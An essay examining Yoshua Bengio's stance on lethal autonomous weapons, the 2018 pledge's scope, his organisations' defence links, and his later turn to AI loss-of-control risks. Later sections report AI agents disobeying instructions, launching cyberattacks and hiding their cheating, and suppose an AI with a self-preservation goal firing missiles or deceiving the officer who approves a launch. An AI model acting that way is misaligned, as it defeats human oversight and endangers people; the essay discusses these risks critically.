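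Bengio signed the boycott letter anyway and is listed on it as a co-founder of Element AI. According to *Can This Startup Break Big Tech's Hold on A.I.?* (Vara, 2018), the company's chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, took a quieter approach, writing to Hanwha to stress that Element AI would not partner with companies building autonomous weapons. He and the scientists soon received assurances that neither KAIST nor Hanwha would build such weapons.

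The investment is not evidence of wrongdoing, since Hanwha funded Element AI rather than the reverse, and Bengio's signature suggests that the money did not keep him silent. Gagné's position is harder to defend. If the boycott's organisers were right about the SGR-A1 sentry robot, Hanwha already made an autonomous weapon and Element AI was already working with such a company. His position holds only if the robot does not count as an autonomous weapon or an investor does not count as a partner.

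After the dispute, Hanwha Asset Management invested in Element AI again when the company raised another C$200 million in September 2019, according to CDPQ's *Element AI Raises CAD $200M (US $151.4M) Series B Round*.

### What the pledge promises

Max Tegmark announced the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, again at the IJCAI conference. According to Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then. Bengio was one of them. Element AI signed as an organisation, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio among Canadians signing global pledge against AI weaponry*. The company had made no commitment of its own when Bengio signed the founders' letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) had 5,218 signatures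 by 2026. That page is dated 6 June 2018, six weeks before the announcement.

The signatories call on governments to create strong norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons. "These currently being absent", they continue, "we will neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. They made the promise because these rules were absent, and it arguably lasts until governments create them. The pledge has no end date, and governments have still not agreed on any law, so no signatory can say that its purpose has lapsed.

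FLI explains in its announcement that "lethal" excludes systems that only defend against other weapons. The pledge covers autonomous sentry guns that shoot people, as the letter to Trudeau did.

The pledge is weaker than the letter to KAIST in one respect, because it does not mention meaningful human control. Read literally, it would allow a signatory to help build a weapon whose operator presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, since the operator has intervened. The signatories also declare that the decision to take a life "should never be delegated to a machine", which suggests a stricter standard, but this is a statement of principle, and their promise covers only weapons that operate without human intervention.

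"Development", "manufacture", "trade" and "use" are fairly clear, but "support" is vague and the pledge does not define it. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method for recognising people in video, and years later an arms company uses it in a drone that hunts people. The researchers did not participate in developing the drone, but they supported it in the loose sense that their work made it easier to build. On that reading, Bengio would have been in breach on the day he signed, because he had spent decades improving deep learning, the obvious technique for recognising targets. "Support" must therefore mean something like knowingly helping with a particular weapon or weapons programme. The researchers could then publish the method but not help the arms company adapt it. However, this reading rewards researchers for not asking what a sponsor wants their work for.

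Owning shares in an arms maker is harder to judge. Buying new shares that a company issues to fund an autonomous weapon plainly supports its development, but buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money. A person with a pension fund may not even know they own such shares. Norway treated ownership itself as a moral matter when it excluded Hanwha, and a signatory could take the same view, but the pledge doesn't require it.

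A research institute with defence partners is a different case, because it may work with them on many projects unrelated to autonomous weapons. The pledge does not cover software that schedules repairs for an air force, but it does cover target selection for a drone that attacks without human approval, and a director who had signed the pledge would break it by approving that project. General grants and the training of students whom an arms company later hires fall between these cases. Counting them as "support" would stretch the word, unless the institute knew that the money or the students were meant for such a weapon.

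The pledge has no monitoring, penalties or reporting requirements, and anyone can sign it through an online form. It is therefore a statement of conscience, useful mainly because colleagues and journalists can quote it back to the people who signed.

### Has Bengio kept it?

The known defence ties of Bengio's organisations are general ones, and none involves an autonomous weapon.

Vara writes that Element AI's founders vowed early on never to build AI for offensive military purposes. This promise was wider than the pledge because it also covered weapons under human control. In 2018 the company became a founding partner of a Canadian robotics research network whose government members included Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's science agency. *Element AI drops out of robotics research-funding group to focus on commercialization* (Patriquin, 2020) describes a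 network for robotics with commercial potential, not a weapons programme. Element AI decided to leave the network in October 2019. ServiceNow, an American business-software company, agreed to buy Element AI in 2020.

Mila had a more direct link with the arms industry. In October 2017, about three weeks before Bengio and his colleagues wrote to Justin Trudeau, the French defence group Thales announced an AI research centre in Montreal "in collaboration with" Mila and two other institutes. Thales (2017) listed armed forces among the users, alongside airlines, railways and satellite operators, and said that the systems would leave full authority with human decision makers. If Thales kept to that, the work was outside the pledge that Bengio signed nine months later, but this conclusion relies on Thales's description of its own products.

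Québec gave Mila another $36 million in February 2026 and hoped that its research and training would benefit several industries, including security and defence (Mila, 2026). By then Hugo Larochelle was Mila's scientific director and Bengio was an adviser.

The sharpest criticism concerns LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to work on technical methods for making AI safe. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, sat on a task force that advised the Canadian government on its AI strategy. He proposed a public investment fund for "dual-use" AI, which has both civilian and military applications. The fund would be part of BOREALIS, a research office in the defence department, and would help Canadian start-ups meet national security needs, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*.

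In their opinion article *The quiet militarization of Canadian AI*, Poulin and Chartier-Edwards called this position surprising for an organisation led by a campaigner against killer robots. They linked it to LawZero's success in persuading the federal government to subsidise its work, and accused Canadian AI of an "ethical and democratic masquerade".

They are right that LawZero's director was asking for more military AI, and that no Canadian law would stop such a fund from investing in autonomous weapons. But the pledge doesn't prohibit military AI. Its first paragraph refers to distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable uses, and a fund for dual-use start-ups could spend all its money on acceptable ones. The proposal was also Ramadori's, although it is fair to ask Bengio whether he agrees with it. If the fund existed and financed a company that made autonomous weapons, there would be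 a real question about whether this counted as "support" under the pledge.

Bengio's statements are consistent with the pledge. Giuliani (2026) reports that Bengio told a parliamentary committee, whose study ended in June 2026, that ethics should take priority even in military AI. Bengio also called for regulation of autonomous weapons and international cooperation on AI in war. He proposed training models to respect legal red lines, but did not ask Canada to keep AI out of its armed forces.

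Nothing known contradicts Bengio's promise, but this is not strong evidence that he has kept it, because defence contracts are often confidential and no one has the job of checking.

### Other signatories, and a company that set conditions

Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis signed as an individual. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a commitment not to pursue weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of the new principles. This did not in itself break the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but it removed a broader safeguard against weapons in general and showed how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. By May 2026 the US government had approached Google DeepMind, among other companies, for defence contracts, and some of its staff were protesting against sales of their technology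 to American and Israeli forces, according to Space War.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let its customer, the Pentagon, use its systems for mass surveillance of citizens or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. McGill University's *AI red lines* (2026) describes these two limits as "red lines". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that even the best models were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. His objection is narrower than the pledge's because it might no longer apply if models improved.

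In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no company doing business with the American military could do business with Anthropic. *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (Reevely, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also to lose its government business. The two sides went to court, though tensions had eased somewhat by May.

Bengio's pledge governs what he does, but not what other people do with his published research. A supplier that controls access to its product can refuse a particular use, and the customer then has to accept the refusal, find another supplier or force the first one to yield. Nobody has much reason to punish a professor for declining to build weapons, but a government that wants a product can punish the company that withholds it, as the Pentagon's response shows. Tegmark concluded in a statement on the Future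 of Life Institute's website that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write the red lines into law.

Even if they became law, those red lines would not cover one of the main military uses of AI. The American armed forces reportedly used Claude to choose and prioritise targets in Iran. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, told Reevely that such systems can propose more targets than people have time to assess properly. As long as an officer approves each strike, the weapon is not fully autonomous, so a signatory of the 2018 pledge could have helped build the software without breaking it.

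## Bengio's reasons for a ban and the objections to them

Bengio gave his reasons for a ban piecemeal, in interviews and short statements. In August 2017 he said he had signed the founders' letter to the UN because the use of AI in autonomous weapons "hurts my sense of ethics" (Conn, 2017, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*). He added that such weapons would probably lead to "a very dangerous escalation" and would hold back AI's good applications. Over the next two years he explained the ethical objection, began to worry about who would control the weapons, and described how a ban could work without every country's consent.

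### Machines without moral understanding

In 2018, during the KAIST boycott, Bengio told Hsu that machines "now and in the foreseeable future" have no understanding of moral values, psychology or social questions. He concluded that a human should be in the loop "in a significant way" when someone's life, well-being or dignity is at stake. He applied the same rule to decisions about keeping a person in jail.

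Bengio developed the comparison with a judge in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He said that deciding whether a prisoner goes free requires an understanding of human psychology and moral values, and that handing such decisions to machines that lack it is "not just crazy; it's wrong". His principle therefore covers any grave decision about a person, with killing as the extreme case.

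Ford objected that Bengio was idealising human judgment. He said a security robot could wait to be shot before firing, which no human guard would do, and that a correctly programmed robot would not be racist. Ronald Arkin had made much the same point in 2015 about robots that need not protect themselves. Bengio conceded that machines might have this advantage one day, but "we're not there yet". He said the problem was both precision and understanding the human context, and he preferred an imperfect human judge to "a machine that doesn't understand what it's doing".

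Arkin and Bengio were worried about different mistakes. If a man runs towards a checkpoint carrying a bundle, a frightened soldier may shoot too early, whereas a robot can risk waiting. But waiting helps only if the robot can eventually tell whether the man is attacking, fleeing or carrying a wounded child. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* takes Bengio's side, arguing that existing AI cannot deduce people's intentions or read the subtle behaviour that distinguishes a civilian from a combatant. *Killer Robots Are Here* describes how forces in Libya reportedly used quadcopters with face and object recognition to find and pursue retreating insurgents. Soldiers may lawfully attack an enemy who is retreating but not one who is surrendering, and recognising his face does not show which he is doing.

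Only evidence can show which kind of mistake kills more people. According to the same article, an expert panel convened by the US government thought the armed forces had a "moral imperative" to research autonomous weapons. That is a reasonable argument for testing Arkin's hypothesis, but not for deploying the weapons before the results are known.

Bengio's moral reason, as he worded it, is also temporary, because it rests on machines' lack of understanding and weakens as they improve. In 2018 he told Ford that computers had "absolutely zero clues" about human context. That no longer fairly describes AI models that can discuss an ambiguous scene or a moral dilemma at length. One can still deny that they really understand, but a general comparing error rates is unlikely to wait for that question to be settled.

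Bengio has since given evidence for a different objection. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, he described AI agents that had acted against instructions, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He was not talking about weapons, but if a system can state a rule and then break it, that is a good reason not to let it choose whom to kill, and today a better reason than ignorance. This objection too would no longer apply if engineers learned to make such systems reliable.

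A permanent ban needs a reason that does not depend on what machines can do. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, gave such a reason in the BBC's *Call to ban killer robots in wars*. He argued that machines cannot be responsible for life-and-death decisions because they are not moral agents. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wants only humans to make such decisions and calls autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" (Hale, 2026, *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*).

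People who hold this view would have to forbid a machine even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, and some people would die who might have lived. The signatories of the Trudeau letter come close to accepting this. Bengio never went that far in his interviews, because he always compared a human with a machine that lacks understanding.

### Escalation and the wrong hands

Bengio did not explain in 2017 how autonomous weapons would cause an escalation. In December 2018 he wrote only, in *The Montréal Declaration*, that they "could destabilize the world order". Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* explains that autonomous weapons could start or widen a conflict without any human decision, and that nobody can predict the result when two such forces meet. For example, if two fleets of armed drones were patrolling either side of a disputed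 border, one could misread a turn by the other as an attack and fire. The other could fire back, and the fighting could spread before either government knew it had begun.

However, armies want autonomy partly because it is fast. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) that his country had to be "faster than the enemy in decision-making" and that AI was a matter of survival. This does not refute Bengio, because if each side needs speed because the other has it, neither will slow down alone, but both would be safer under a treaty that slowed them equally. The danger of escalation is also greatest between armed states that are still at peace, above all nuclear ones. It is a much weaker argument against a drone that Ukraine uses on the front line of a war that has been going on for years.

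In 2019 Bengio talked more about misuse. The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (2019) describes his fear that the weapons could get into the wrong hands, which for him included those of governments. In an interview with Nature that April, reported by Common Dreams, he said the most worrying work was happening out of sight, in military laboratories, security organisations and companies that serve governments or the police. He also said people in power could use AI to keep and increase that power.

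This may be the best of his security arguments. A ruler who orders a massacre needs soldiers willing to carry it out, and some may refuse. Walsh of UNSW points out that autonomous weapons, unlike humans, will not hesitate to commit atrocities, even genocide. Stuart Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction". An attacker with autonomous drones can expand an attack by buying more of them, without needing more pilots.

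One objection is that the people Bengio fears most will ignore a ban. Walsh answered in 2015 that terrorists would at least find no autonomous weapons for sale, but that matters less if they can easily build their own. Choussat (2026) argues that most of the technology for a small autonomous weapon already exists, including airframes the size of a fist and software that tracks human targets.

The third reason Bengio gave in 2017, that weapons would hurt AI's good applications, has proved the weakest. Autonomous drones have reportedly killed soldiers, yet in September 2026 Bengio described companies as racing to build ever more powerful AI. He had told The New York Times that "you can't blame the inventor of algebra for war". If the public is equally forgiving, AI's reputation will survive its military uses. The argument also appeals mainly to researchers, since a government that expects an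 invasion has little reason to put the reputation of computer science first.

### Landmines and the theory of stigma

Bengio never expected every country to obey a ban. Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried* reproduces part of his November 2018 interview with MIT Technology Review. He said "we need to make it immoral" to have lethal autonomous weapons, by changing the culture as well as laws and treaties. Some people warned that a rogue country would build them anyway. He replied that the aim was to make that country feel guilty, and that others could build defences against it.

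When Bengio signed the pledge in July 2018, he cited landmines as a precedent. He told the Guardian that the approach had worked for mines "thanks to international treaties and public shaming", even though the United States had not joined the treaty. He said American companies had stopped making them anyway. Common Dreams quoted the remarks in *World's Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Pledge Aimed at Averting 'Dystopian Future'*.

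The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not, so the treaty never covered several of the largest armies. Even so, its members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and legal trade in them almost disappeared.

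Bengio was right that American production of mines had stopped, but shame is probably only part of the reason. Arms companies sell mines mainly to governments, so they had little reason to keep factories open once the US government stopped ordering. Stigma probably influenced the government first, and then the companies through the loss of its orders. If so, shaming the makers of autonomous weapons will achieve little while defence ministries are eager to buy.

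The mine ban treaty faced a harder test in 2024 and 2025. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because they thought the military threat from Russia had grown. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced in June 2025 that it was leaving too, although under the treaty a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war.

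All five of those states border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across Ukraine. The stigma lasted more than two decades while members felt safe, and it gave way first among members whose neighbour outside the treaty looked ready to attack. The great majority of members stayed, so the stigma did not collapse. But the withdrawals count against Bengio's theory in the case where he most needs it to hold, because Russia also opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons.

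Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise than mines for two further reasons. Armies expect autonomy to be decisive, whereas many generals could do without mines, which mostly harmed civilians long after the fighting had ended. Governments that use autonomous weapons are also harder to shame, because after a drone strike they can plausibly say that a person chose the target, whereas a mine is easy to recognise.

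### Weapons that kill drones and weapons that kill people

Bengio told MIT Technology Review that he was "very firmly against" military uses of AI. When asked about non-lethal uses, he said he did not want to prevent those. He saw "a big difference" between defensive weapons that destroy drones and offensive weapons that target humans, though both can use AI. He similarly told Ford that using AI to destroy an enemy's autonomous weapons is good and might help to stop the race, and that "what is immoral is to have these robots kill humans".

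An interceptor, a drone built to bring down other drones, passes this test easily, and such drones are needed. After a small swarm attacked a Russian air base in Syria in January 2018, Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, said that human-directed weapons could deal with a few drones but doubted that they could deal with 103, let alone 1,000 (Center for Public Integrity, 2018). If he was right, a rule that required a person to approve every shot would leave defenders open to the very weapons Bengio wants to stop, a problem his exemption avoids.

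An interceptor built for defence still kills the crew if it mistakes a helicopter for a large drone. Engineers could also turn it into an attack drone by giving much the same airframe and tracking software a different list of targets. Defence alone may not be enough. Griffin wanted more work on offensive weapons too, and Choussat stresses the limits of counter-drone technology.

Bengio's exemption also depends on military organisations, since only they and their contractors are likely to build the defences he recommends. Outsiders would have to take their word that a system was purely defensive, yet Bengio said in the same interview that he did not completely trust military organisations, because "they tend to put duty before morality".

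A strike drone used by a country under invasion is the harder case, but much of what Ukraine already does is compatible with Bengio's view. The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes terminal guidance, in which a weapon locks onto a target during its final approach and completes the strike without further human help, even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot in the last seconds. If the pilot chose the target, a person still made the decision that matters.

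Many other systems now in development go further and can identify enemy vehicles on their own, and the drone maker SkyFall is quietly testing some that single out people. A senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described an earlier test of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

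Bengio's principle forbids autonomous drones that hunt people, even in self-defense, because it depends on what a weapon attacks and not on who started the war. An autonomous drone that hunts tanks is a less clear case. One could argue that it does not target humans because its software looks for a vehicle, but a tank usually has a crew. Bengio called it immoral for machines to kill people, so he would presumably have to forbid this drone too, unless a person had chosen the tank.

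Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister for six months in 2026, rejected any such limit. In The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots*, he said, "The world needs security, and only autonomous weapons can ensure it." After losing the post, he repeated in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible, because "that is how we preserve the lives of our soldiers".

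Fedorov's point about soldiers' lives is serious, but it mostly supports unmanned weapons in general, since a remotely piloted drone also keeps its operator away from the front. Full autonomy saves more lives only when jamming stops the pilot from controlling the drone, when there are too few pilots, or when a person would react too slowly. Those situations exist and may become common, and in them Bengio's rule would lead to more deaths on the defender's side. He has not said how he would justify those deaths to Ukrainians.

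### From misuse to loss of control

In 2018 Bengio considered autonomous weapons an urgent problem and thought concern about runaway AI distracted from it. He told Ford that warnings about superintelligence were "science fiction as far as I'm concerned" and that the debate should turn to short-term dangers such as weapons. In March 2019 he called the idea of a machine turning on its creator "ridiculous".

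By November 2023 Bengio had changed his mind and connected the two dangers. In *Militaries will use AI to wage deadlier biological and chemical warfare*, an essay for the Canadian magazine Maclean's, he wrote that programmers might inadvertently create AI with a goal of preserving itself. The most dangerous scenario he could imagine was an AI able to fire missiles autonomously. He thought this could happen within five to 20 years and, at the extreme, might threaten humanity's survival.

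Bengio's earlier arguments for a ban concerned people misusing weapons that work, whereas this one concerns an AI that nobody controls using them. It supports keeping capable AI agents away from weapons more directly than it supports a ban on autonomous weapons. A simple drone whose software only recognises tanks has no goals of its own, and requiring an officer's approval to launch a missile offers little protection if an AI can forge the approval or deceive the officer. Still, an uncontrolled AI would face one less obstacle if the weapons could fire without human action.

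In the essay Bengio also asked for worldwide agreements "to forbid AI's military use", or at least a treaty that would let inspectors audit laboratories whose technology might help design dangerous weapons. Read literally, the first request would rule out the interceptors he had welcomed in 2018. He may have meant that, but one phrase in a short magazine essay is little evidence, and he immediately offered a weaker alternative. He acknowledged that AI weapons are harder to check than nuclear ones because they move "easily, silently and cheaply". As a first control he suggested making organisations apply to use the specialised chips that large AI systems need. That might restrain the makers of the most powerful models, but it would hardly affect a small drone that runs on ordinary parts.

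Since then he has spoken mostly about AI in general. In September 2025 he and Geoffrey Hinton signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026. A year later he wanted guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls and considered autonomous AI agents the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). His speech to the Security Council that month named catastrophic misuse, concentrated power and loss of control as the three global threats. He asked that no company or country develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, but he did not mention autonomous weapons, even though the UN conference on them was less than two months away. His priorities had changed, but he also called for regulation of autonomous weapons before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2026.

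Hinton, who co-wrote the Trudeau letter with Bengio, has publicly reconsidered. In October 2023 he was still asking governments to commit to not building battlefield robots (Fortune, 2023). In June 2026 he told NBC News that the question was "more complicated than I used to think". *‘Godfather of AI’ Says War in Ukraine Changed His View* (2026) reports that he had once believed people should "try very hard" to prevent lethal autonomous weapons, but that the war in Ukraine had complicated matters. Çıtak (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict*, quotes his reason: "Ukraine is surviving because of drones." Hinton called the situation "a mess" and found it hard to argue that one country should go without technology now integral to modern war.

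Hinton did not say that he now opposes a ban. He acknowledged that human pilots operate most of Ukraine's drones. The country's survival so far shows the value of drones, but it would count against a ban on autonomous weapons only if piloted drones stopped being enough. His remark about one country going without is harder to answer, because it applies to any treaty that Ukraine obeys and Russia does not.

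One possible reply, based on the distinction Bengio drew in 2018, is that Ukraine may use AI to shoot down drones and guide its own, as long as people choose the human targets. But he drew that distinction more than three years before Russia's full-scale invasion, and neither his 2023 essay nor his Security Council speech applies it to a country in Ukraine's position.
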